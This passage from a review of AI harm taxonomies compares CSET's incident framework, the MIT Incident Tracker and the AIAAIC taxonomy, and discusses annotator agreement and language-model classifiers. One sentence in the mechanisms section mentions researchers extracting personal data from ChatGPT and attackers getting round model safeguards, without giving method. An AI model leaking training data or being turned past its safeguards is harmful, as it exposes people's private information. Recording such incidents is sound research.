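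The Causal Taxonomy began as a 2016 list of "pathways to dangerous AI" by Roman Yampolskiy. Its three factors (entity, intent and timing) each have an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

| Factor | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI system 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

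The most common combination, at 18%, was deliberate harm by a human using a deployed system, such as voice-cloning fraud. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author presented it, so the table shows where authors place the blame. They accept that the choice between human and AI is often too simple. For example, both contribute when a doctor follows a machine's wrong diagnosis.

### What makes a representational harm harmful

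The disability review quotes a chatbot story in which Tom's friends tell him he can't play basketball because he is in a wheelchair. Wang and colleagues classify this as an information harm because the claim is false. The claim is also a stereotype, and researchers disagree about what the harm of a stereotype is.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed existing definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all of them rest on something observable, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They call these definitions behaviourist and argue that behaviour is only evidence of the harm, which is itself a change in what somebody believes, notices, intends or feels that may later damage a person. Suppose a lender's software wrongly marks an applicant as a credit risk, but the bank lends her the money anyway. She has lost nothing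 material, but if the label makes her think badly of herself, she may have suffered a representational harm that no outsider could see.

One of their reasons is that a definition based on behaviour treats exposure to a stereotype as if it always led to belief. It also leaves open whether a biased output causes inequality or only reflects it. Some negative associations may be useful. Software that shows less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly and help a government design better policy. The same act can also have several causes. Violence against a group might come from stress or pressure to conform, so it does not by itself show what changed in people's minds.

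Chien and Danks suggest detecting such changes with questionnaires that psychologists already use, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for people who fear confirming a stereotype. They admit that surveying people after every use would irritate them and bias their answers, and that companies will often have to infer mental changes from behaviour. A company that accepted their definition might therefore collect much the same data as before.

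Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) start from the system's output in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. The philosopher J. L. Austin developed speech act theory to explain how people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" says certain words (the locution), makes a request (the illocution), and may get someone to pass it (the perlocution). Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutions. They treat representational harm as a perlocution, which occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or opportunity than others.

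Their definitions depend on how a sentence presents likeness and difference. A stereotyping sentence, such as "older workers are set in their ways", presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some trait as the mark of a genuine member. A demeaning sentence, such as "older workers are a nuisance", also sets a group apart, in a way that takes power from it, but offers no mark of genuine membership. An erasing sentence takes power from a group by denying differences that matter. A manager does this by insisting that workers of every age face the same obstacles when they don't. The researchers divide all three into finer patterns that annotators can look for in a text, such as comparing a group to children or playing down its past suffering.

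Alienation appears under two headings in the five groups, and distinguishing acts from their effects helps to sort it. Corvi and colleagues class an output that ignores a relevant social category as a pattern of erasure, and a person's feeling of being cut off as an effect. They also argue that reifying social categories and denying people the chance to identify themselves are built-in consequences of describing people as members of groups, not separate kinds of act. Katzman and colleagues had treated denying self-identification as a possible cause of representational harms. Under Corvi and colleagues' account, only three of the scoping review's six representational sub-types remain as separate kinds of act.

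Corvi and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, because they classify a system's outputs and Chien and Danks classify the effects of those outputs on people. Some of the apparent conflict comes from the word "behaviour", which Chien and Danks mostly use for how people treat one another and Corvi and colleagues use for what a system produces. But the two groups still disagree about when harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues hold that generating the sentence is enough to entrench a hierarchy further, so the basketball story does harm as soon as the chatbot writes it. Chien and Danks hold that the story does harm only if it changes how somebody thinks or feels, for example if a boy in a wheelchair reads it and gives up on sport.

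The complaint about cause and effect is partly justified here, since it is hard to see how anyone could measure what a single sentence adds to a hierarchy. Diberardino and colleagues object that scholars confuse harms with wrongs, and their distinction suggests that an insulting reply that changes nobody's mind may be wrong without being harmful. Starting from outputs still has a large practical advantage, because annotators can check ten thousand chatbot replies for stereotyping without interviewing any readers, and record an effect only where somebody reports one.

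The speech act account covers text, one utterance at a time. An image generator that draws every nurse as a woman would need different treatment, because no single picture of a female nurse is a stereotype and the stereotype appears only across many pictures. Corvi and colleagues expect their framework could cover such cases with some adaptation.

### Reducing harms or changing systems

Some critics object to working through a list of harms at all. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, compares it to whac-a-mole, in which every mole a player hits soon pops up again. The article does not mention Shelby and colleagues, but the objection applies to any scheme like theirs.

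Johnson retells the communications scholar Mike Ananny's account of exam software at the University of Southern California. The software watches students at home for signs of cheating, and a task force found that it made more errors with dark-skinned students. It was also built as if every student had a quiet room, and the university relied on such tools because its business model combined large classes with very little labour. An engineer looking for the fault in the data would miss both of these problems. If the supplier equalised the error rates, the software would still flag a student who shares a bedroom. It might also flag the student in the disability review whose eye condition causes uncontrolled movements.

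The scoping review's subtitle, "Scoping a Taxonomy for Harm Reduction", suggests a reply. In public health, harm reduction means making a dangerous activity less damaging without waiting for it to stop, for example by giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. Shelby and colleagues wrote for product teams. These teams cannot reform a university's finances, but they can stop their software from flagging eye movements, which would help students who sit exams this term. The taxonomy also includes loss of agency and harms to society, so a team using it could conclude that it should not build the product at all.

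This is a good defence of the list, but it is weaker when a system's purpose is the problem, which Wang and colleagues suspect is often the case for disabled people. More accurate sign-language translation would mean fewer mistakes for Deaf patients but also make it easier for a hospital to dismiss its interpreters. A team that tracked only translation errors would record an improvement and miss this risk.

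### Delay, repetition and counting

A harm can appear in a literature review only after it has happened or a researcher has foreseen it, and somebody has published a paper about it. Reviewing the papers then takes more time. The disability researchers Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2024) began their search in January 2024 and took papers up to the end of 2023. They had a draft with 48 patterns by July, but the final version came out in 2025. By then many more people were using consumer AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not fully captured its effects. Slattery and colleagues shorten the delay by considering new documents twice a year, but they cannot remove it because they rely on published frameworks. They observe that most of these frameworks still concentrate on language models rather than AI agents.

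Authors also borrow from earlier lists, so harms identified early tend to reappear. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74 documents, all closely related, and one was the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy. The disability review has a similar imbalance. Blind and visually impaired people appear in 23 of its 76 papers, partly because so much of the research concerns computer vision, while people with learning or cognitive disabilities get far less attention.

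The counts in the two reviews don't measure how often harms occur, and they differ widely for the same kind of harm. "Unequal performance across groups", the subdomain nearest to quality-of-service harm, makes up about 1% of the entries in the MIT repository, while service or benefit loss alone makes up 16% of the instances in the disability review. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their distribution as a picture of the real world. Only 10% of the harms they found were allocative, which they attribute to choosing venues that study individual users, so the figure doesn't show that software seldom deprives disabled people of jobs or benefits.

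Slattery and colleagues also state that their data do not capture how likely or severe a risk is. Yet they suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the share of risks attributed to human decisions and technical standards for the share attributed to AI systems. Those shares come from counting entries in other people's lists, so a regulator who divided a budget by them would be spending according to what authors had chosen to write about. Experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues rated dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the most severe of the 24 risks, although only 26% of the documents mention the first and 21% the second.

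## The CSET framework for classifying harm in incident reports

An incident report describes something that happened, or nearly happened, to somebody. Whoever classifies it has to decide whether the event was a harm, whether an AI system was sufficiently involved, and which category it belongs in. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework CSET developed for making these decisions consistently.

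CSET researchers spent a year annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID, refining their definitions as they learned how varied the incidents were. They also discussed the problem with other bodies interested in tracking AI harm, including the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hoffmann and Frase judged each part of the framework by whether it helped describe an incident in enough detail and whether it helped group similar incidents together. These aims can conflict. A form with a separate box for every circumstance of a car crash would describe each crash well, but no two completed forms would match, so the crashes would be hard to group.

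The framework leaves several definitions to the organisations that adopt it. CSET made its own version for the AIID, with firmer definitions and fewer categories.

### Four elements of an AI harm

An AI harm must have four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experiences, a system that counts as AI, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, and a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have.

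The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a piece of infrastructure or the natural environment. In the AIID version, a tangible harm such as an injury requires a specific victim who is identifiable in principle, while an intangible harm such as discrimination requires only a group that can be described. In the loan example, the refused applicant meets the first standard, and women with gaps in their employment meet the second. The lower standard lets annotators record harms even when no report could list everyone affected, as when Google's advertising software showed adverts for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people.

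The framework does not define AI, because researchers who study all algorithms need a broader definition than those who study image generators. The AIID version covers machine learning and other contemporary techniques but leaves out statistical formulas, fixed rules and traditional automation. This excludes a formula with a multiplier for race that American doctors used for decades to estimate kidney function. A 2019 study showed that the formula underestimated the risk to Black patients, probably affecting the care of tens of thousands. The harm to those patients would have been the same if a neural network had produced the estimate, and it falls outside the data only because CSET had to limit its scope.

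Deciding whether a harm is directly linked to an AI system takes the most judgement. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase exclude the crash because the train's AI played no part in it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian. They include the collision because the car's AI model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised the victim too late.

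The exclusion of the Delhi crash is debatable, because a train without automation would have had a driver in the cab, who might have noticed that the brakes were off and prevented the crash. CSET's annotators also used a looser test than the framework's. On their form, reproduced on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, a link exists if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently.

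A system can cause an AI harm without malfunctioning, as when someone uses an image generator to make fake pornography of a real woman. According to a summary of the framework on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, a hiring tool causes harm if it recommends candidates by name and this leads to discrimination, but a phone with an AI assistant is not the cause if a child accidentally rings an expensive number.

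The annotators' form has separate questions about the harm, the victim, the system, and the link between the system and the harm, followed by an overall judgement on whether the incident meets CSET's definition of AI harm. Researchers who disagree with CSET about what counts as AI can therefore still find the cases it excluded. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 annotated incidents in law enforcement met the definition, compared with only 6 of 15 in education.

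### Harm events, near misses and issues

Hoffmann and Frase explain the difference between actual and potential harm using the example of a self-driving car that cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car drives through the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If nobody is near the junction, it is a non-imminent harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone another day. A similar near miss happened in 2016, when an Uber in self-driving mode ran a red light and almost hit another car.

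The car makes the same mistake each time, so an engineer learns the same thing from all three cases. This is a good reason to record issues as well as events. Developers can also discover an issue before any dangerous drive. For example, they know that snow degrades a car's sensor data and makes lanes and obstacles harder to detect, and partly automated cars already drive in winter.

The AIID version defines a near miss as a case where only randomness, luck or an "atypical intervention" prevented the harm. Under this definition, an annotator could classify the earlier loan officer example only if the news report described the bank's normal routine. If officers rarely look at the scores, catching the wrongful refusal was an atypical intervention and the case is a near miss. If they check every file, the bank's safeguard worked as usual, and an annotator would probably record the faulty scoring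 as an issue.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe it and verify it afterwards. The framework's five suggested categories of tangible harm are harm to physical health or safety, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure and the environment. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, although its cause and its consequences may be visible. For example, a child who watches a violent video may cry, but the harm could be just as real if the child did not. The five suggested categories of intangible harm are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms, and infringement of privacy. Both lists also have an "other" category.

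A single harm is either tangible or intangible, but an event can involve both kinds, as when the Dutch tax authority's system drove families into debt and singled out immigrants. One kind can also lead to the other. For example, someone who pays for treatment after a psychological harm also suffers a financial loss.

CSET separates tangible from intangible harm mainly because people agree more about tangible harm. Its annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club used an AI camera to follow the ball, but it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the play. Some people would call this an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered distress. If CSET had put both kinds of harm in one list, disputes like this would have made the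 whole count less reliable.

CSET puts a pedestrian's broken leg under physical health, whereas the scoping review places it awkwardly under interpersonal harm. The CSET framework has no separate categories for stereotyping and erasure, so these have to go under content or differential treatment.

"Detrimental content" also fits awkwardly in a list of harms. According to the annotators' form, it includes insults, deepfakes, misinformation and scam emails, which are often not harmful in themselves but can lead to injury or loss. The category therefore records what a system produced, which is easier to check than how the output affected people.

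### What the AIID version left out

CSET kept all the framework's categories of tangible harm in the AIID version and defined them broadly. Any injury counts, even scraped skin, and the number of people injured is not weighted by severity. Financial loss includes being unable to get something of monetary value, so the refused loan would qualify.

The list of intangible harms shrank to three: detrimental content, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or disability, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they were relatively frequent in the AIID, mattered to people who work on AI and policy, and were fairly easy to assess with confidence. They left privacy and psychological harm for possible later editions.

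Difficulty of assessment is a better explanation than rarity for why CSET dropped psychological harm, since a news story seldom contains good evidence of somebody's state of mind. CSET had applied an earlier edition of its taxonomy, from 2021, to 100 incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators found actual or near psychological harm in 18 of them, compared with 17 for harm to physical health. Only harm to social or political systems was more common, at 19.

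The consequences are clearest for fake pornography, which Hoffmann and Frase describe as damaging the victim's reputation and mind. An annotator using the AIID version can record that detrimental content was involved and whether the victim was a minor, but has no category for the reputational or psychological damage. Privacy harms also lack a category. The framework's own examples include people whose photographs researchers extracted from image generators trained on them. In the AIID version, this could count only as a violation of rights, so anyone searching the data for privacy incidents would have no label to search by.

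CSET also stopped separating actual from potential harm for the intangible types. Hoffmann and Frase found the distinction less clear than for tangible harm, and the reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. For example, a journalist can establish that a video platform recommended a racist clip, but rarely whether the recommendation hurt a particular viewer. Leaving the question open is more honest than guessing, but it means users of the data cannot tell how many incidents actually harmed someone. This applies to the 37 incidents that met CSET's definition of AI harm and in which race was a basis for differential treatment.

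Annotation was slow. Two people classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. CSET discontinued the work in June 2024, after annotating nearly 300 incidents in two years. The AIID had already contained more than 540 incidents a year earlier.

### Sorting by technical cause

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy addresses questions that CSET's harm categories do not, such as why the Uber car recognised its victim too late. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) explains how to apply the taxonomy to news reports, which seldom contain technical detail.

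The annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the report. They then look up the technology used in earlier incidents with the same goal and combine this with expert knowledge to work out what the new system probably used. They then infer the likely causes of failure in the same way. They mark each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only probable, and link it to the passages that support it.

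In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were potential rather than known. Annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 causes of failure, so the scheme often produces a list of possible causes instead of identifying one. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists generalisation failure, where a system copes badly with situations unlike those in its training data, as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents. Distributional bias, a skew in the training data, is a known cause in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25.

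CSET's annotators have an easier task in one respect, because reporters can usually find out whether somebody died but not which part of the software was at fault. However, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents and both taxonomies, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent or severity of harm is unavoidable in incident reporting.

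Looking for technical causes of harm is least useful when there was no technical fault. For example, Starbucks introduced software that scheduled shifts to match predicted customer numbers. The software cut costs as intended, but workers' schedules changed constantly at short notice, and their weekly hours varied so much that they could not rely on their income.

### Six mechanisms of harm

The Starbucks case comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study of how the use of an AI system leads to harm. Hoffmann reviewed the more than 200 incidents that CSET had annotated by then, looked for recurring patterns in the chain of events between a system's deployment and the harm, and identified six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. Because CSET had not picked those incidents at random, Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents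 from the AIID.

Harm by design is harm that the developer intends. The AIID contains dozens of incidents involving apps used to make sexual images of people, mostly women and girls, without their consent. The category also includes weapons that armies may use lawfully, so an incident can belong here even if no one broke a rule.

Misuse happens when the user intends harm but the developer does not. In one example, antisemitic groups online labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Since no such product exists, Google's image search returned only those pictures for the phrase.

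In an attack on an AI system, someone exploits a weakness to extract information, degrade the system's performance or stop it working. For example, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal phone numbers and home addresses from its training data. Most attacks in the AIID are experiments like this one. In the incidents that did real harm, attackers were often trying to get round a model's safeguards so that they could misuse it.

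AI failure covers errors, malfunctions and biased output. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. A court case revealed that mistakes in how the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy had led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. If the algorithm worked by fixed rules, it would not count as AI under CSET's 2023 definition for the AIID.

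Failures of human oversight occur when people who should catch a system's mistakes let them through. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to check whether candidates had sent someone else to sit an English test for British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. ETS declared a result invalid only if two members of staff agreed, yet it invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deporting people.

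Integration harm is an unintended result of putting a working system into an unsuitable setting, as at Starbucks. Another example is Chicago's gunfire detection system, which led to about 70 police dispatches a day. An evaluation found that officers then reached emergency callers more slowly and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Callers affected by this would have no reason to suspect an AI system, so the database probably underrepresents such harms.

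In the random sample, AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Hoffmann could not tell whether another 48 were harm by design or misuse, because the reports did not show whether someone had built a model for a harmful purpose or abused an existing one. The distinction matters because a ban on harmful apps would not stop people from abusing a general-purpose image generator. The counts add up to more than 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident.

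Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional. This result depends partly on a rule that counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. An incident in which a company ignored an obvious danger to save money could therefore fall into the same category as one caused by an honest mistake.

The data are not enough to support the further conclusion that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with a model's capability. The incidents show that simple, single-purpose systems can ruin lives. But measuring a correlation would require knowing how many systems of each kind were in use and how often each caused harm, and an incident database contains only the cases that went wrong.

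The mechanisms are most useful for choosing a remedy, because the harm category alone is not enough to identify one. For example, Starbucks workers and the victims of a voice-cloning fraud both lose money. Better security might stop the fraud but would not help the workers, who needed to be consulted before the software was introduced.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Human annotators have not kept up with the AIID, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the taxonomies it hosts covers the whole database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a large language model to classify incidents. The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page.

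In the tool's first step, the model summarises all the reports of an incident, lists the harms they mention, and assigns the incident to categories in the MIT repository's causal and domain taxonomies. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short justification for every decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

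Mylius added the harm ratings because the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property. The ten original categories follow CSET's framework and include the privacy category that CSET had left out of its own AIID version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since expanded its *Harm Taxonomy* to 13 categories by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

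| Type of harm | CSET framework | CSET's AIID version | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health or safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Property, infrastructure, environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detrimental content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential treatment | Yes | Protected characteristics only | Yes |
| Rights and democratic norms | Two categories | One category | Two categories |
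| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Optional addition | No | Yes |
| Epistemic harm | No separate category | Misinformation, under detrimental content | Yes |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | No separate category | Abuse material, under detrimental content | Yes |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says only that it made the three additions for the tracker, but the gaps in CSET's scheme suggest the reasons. The AIID version had no category for psychological harm. It covered epistemic harm, meaning damage to what people know or believe, only as misinformation, which describes the material rather than its effect on readers. Sexual abuse material shared a category with insults and scam emails, so nobody could count it or rate its severity separately.

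Each category has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The original scale ran from 0 to 10. According to the update notes of the AI Incident Tracker (2025), the shorter scale was meant to remove ambiguities and make grading more consistent. A "negligible" rating can mean either that the harm was trivial or that no harm of that type was reported.

Mylius does not treat the levels as equivalent across categories, so a 4 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. However, one of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's ready-made charts sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category. Anyone who uses it to find the worst incidents is assuming that the levels are equivalent.

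In the tracker's data, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Hoffmann's random sample from the whole database therefore makes deliberate harm look rarer than it is among recent reports.

Like CSET, the tracker rates single incidents and misses harm that builds up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. At one point only one incident in the database had a rating above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page. Data centres use electricity and water every day, but this rarely produces an event that a journalist could report as an incident.

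In early spot checks, Mylius found that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on the old scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared eight language models with two experts on ten incidents. Several models matched the experts' agreed severity ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, though the experts' agreement with each other was not high. The pilot covered only the ten older categories, so it did not test whether a model can judge psychological harm from a news report, which CSET had avoided asking its own annotators to do.

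## The AIAAIC taxonomy and whether annotators agree

CSET wrote its categories for trained annotators, whereas AIAAIC wanted a taxonomy that anyone could use, including journalists, campaigners and people who have been harmed. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that most earlier schemes serve practitioners and governments and overlook the wider public.

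### An open working group

In June 2023 AIAAIC put out an open call for volunteers. More than 25 people joined, including lawyers, journalists, sociologists and computer scientists. They met at least once a fortnight and decided by rough consensus, meaning the group could go ahead once it had considered every serious objection, even if some members still disagreed.

The volunteers combined all three ways of making a taxonomy. They reviewed earlier schemes, including those by CSET and by Shelby and colleagues, along with several human rights charters. They drew on more than 1,500 incidents and issues in AIAAIC's repository. They also showed a draft to outside experts on subjects such as economics, disinformation and sustainability, and emailed about 50 repository users to ask what they needed.

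Using so many sources probably made the list more complete, but it is hard to tell what evidence supports any one category. For example, the list includes the loss of the right to take part in "free elections at reasonable intervals by secret ballot". That phrase comes from a 1952 protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its inclusion doesn't show that an AI system has ever kept anyone from voting.

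### Nine types and 69 specific harms

The working group defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" resulting from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. Annotators therefore don't have to decide whether a piece of software counts as AI. The kidney function formula that CSET left out of its data would qualify under this definition.

| Harm type | Specific harms | Examples |
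|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | Identity theft; loss of copyright |
| Physical | 4 | Bodily injury; loss of life |
| Psychological | 11 | Addiction; radicalisation; trauma |
| Reputational | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | 7 | Loss of earnings; monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 11 | Discrimination; loss of privacy; wrongful arrest |
| Societal and cultural | 15 | Stereotyping; job losses; cheating |
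| Political and economic | 7 | Electoral interference; concentration of power |
| Environmental | 8 | Carbon emissions; excessive water use |

The specific harms are not mutually exclusive, but the group intends similar entries under different types to mean different things. For instance, one person's failing health is a physical harm, while failing health across a whole community is damage to public health, a societal harm. This rule is easy to apply, but it is less clear how to choose between "benefits/entitlements loss" and "loss of social rights and access to public services", which both come under human rights and both mention housing. A family that loses its housing support because of a software error seems to fit either.

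Some labels could also mislead the public, for whom the group wrote them. The taxonomy defines "sexualisation" as "sexual interest in a technology or application". Under that definition, fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl fit better under other labels, such as objectification or harassment, though someone classifying them would naturally choose "sexualisation". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, uses the word for just such a case, in which students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nudes of their classmates.

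Annotators list every harm they find in an incident, even when several are of the same type. In one case from the repository, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. An annotator could record trauma, a loss of liberty and a loss of dignity.

Annotators also label each harm "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. The handcuffed student's loss of liberty is actual, but the trauma is only potential unless a report says the student suffered it. Annotators don't have to guess what happened, but the label depends on what the reporter asked.

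A potential harm in this sense differs from a hazard because it can follow from an event that has already happened. Even specialists have confused the two. The International AI Safety Report described AIAAIC's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards, according to an article on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website.

### A test without a published score

The working group tested its draft taxonomy in nine rounds between February and April 2024. Members produced more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents from the repository. They picked some incidents at random and others because they were clearly different from one another. After each round, the group compared the annotations, collected comments and revised the taxonomy where members had disagreed.

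The group's software also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, for every incident. Abercrombie and colleagues do not publish an average score. They say only that they expect the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improves, but probably never reach it. So readers can't tell how well the annotators agreed, or whether nine rounds of revision helped.

Even a high score would have been weak evidence that the public can use the taxonomy. All the annotators belonged to the working group, so they could draw on months of discussion about what the categories were supposed to mean. The group acknowledges that nobody outside it had yet tried the taxonomy.

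### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this by comparing how often they disagree with how often they would disagree if somebody shuffled their answers at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two annotators decide whether each of ten incidents involved psychological harm. Both say yes to five and no to three. They disagree on the other two, each saying yes to a different one. The observed disagreement is 2 out of 10, or 0.20.

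Together they gave 20 answers, 12 yes and 8 no. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from these 20 would differ. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 12/20 × 8/19, and the chance of drawing a no and then a yes is the same. These add up to about 0.505, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60.

The correction matters a great deal when a harm is rare, even if the score seems harsh for two people who agreed on 80% of the incidents. Suppose two annotators read 100 incidents and each finds environmental damage in just one, but not the same one. They agree on 98% of the incidents but never on a case of environmental damage, and their alpha is slightly below zero.

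An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff's convention, in which a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The 0.60 in the example is below both ranges. A high alpha doesn't show that the annotators are right, since two people who misread a definition in the same way will still agree.

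### What people disagree about

Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators agreed more about deaths than about intangible harm, but they give no agreement score. They note that countries interpret libel so differently that people look for the most favorable country to sue in. Libel is one of AIAAIC's 69 specific harms, and most of the others are also intangible, so AIAAIC's annotators probably had more to disagree about than CSET's.

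CSET reduced the variation between its annotators by refining its definitions and examples, but could not remove it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* partly attributes the remaining variation to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. A group of volunteers from many countries might therefore score lower on agreement than a team of similar colleagues, but that would not necessarily be a fault, because the volunteers might notice a harm that the colleagues would all miss.

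Jiao and colleagues do publish agreement scores. They classified 1,331 incidents involving children, 141 of them from AIAAIC, using categories based partly on those of Shelby and colleagues. Two team members classified incidents independently, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 before the two discussed their differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure that led to it.

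Annotators agreed least on categories that are open to dispute, such as improper versus malicious use. Telling these two apart depends on what the user intended, which a news story may not reveal. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional. Their agreement score for harm categories is respectable, but it may not carry over to the AIAAIC taxonomy, because they allowed only one harm to the child and one to the wider population per incident, whereas AIAAIC's annotators can list any number.

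The two annotators agreed less about when to flag a plausible worst case. They used this flag when a report did not confirm that the harm had fully happened. Their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.58, the same as it would be for the ten imaginary incidents above. The flag resembles AIAAIC's "potential" label, so that label may be just as hard to apply consistently.

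Annotators who can choose several labels often agree in part. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready (2024)*, which sets out a taxonomy of AI security incidents, measures this with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If one annotator chooses injury, trauma and loss of privacy, and another chooses only injury and trauma, they score 2/3.

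Agreement among the coders in that study ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 per incident and averaged 0.71. The index does not correct for chance, so this is weaker agreement than an alpha of 0.71 would be. The coders disagreed most about harm. Two of them had much less background in it than the third, as the researchers point out, and most members of the public would have even less.

### Language models as annotators

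The same researchers tried ChatGPT as a coder, and its overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55. Newer models do better. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its tracker's classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming.

Agreement between experts can be low. In the ten-incident pilot of June 2026, the two experts' ratings of harm severity had a weighted kappa of only 0.31, which is "fair" on a common scale for interpreting kappa. The weighting counts a gap of three levels nine times as much as a gap of one. Their kappa was 0.56, or "moderate", when they placed incidents in the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act.

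The score of 0.31 may understate how much the experts agreed about severity. They rated every incident for ten types of harm, and most incidents probably involved only a few of these. If so, most of the ratings were "negligible", which would lower the score for the same reason as in the example of rare environmental damage.

The comparison also favours the models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative scored them against labels the experts agreed on after discussion, but scored the experts against each other's first answers. Discussion should remove some careless mistakes, so a model could match the agreed labels better than the experts had matched each other, even if it was no better a judge than either of them.

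On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The team asked one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 equalled or beat the experts' agreement with each other on all five of the tracker's taxonomies. This is encouraging, but the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents. It plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

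The same model can also put an incident in a different category from one run to the next. When the team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time.

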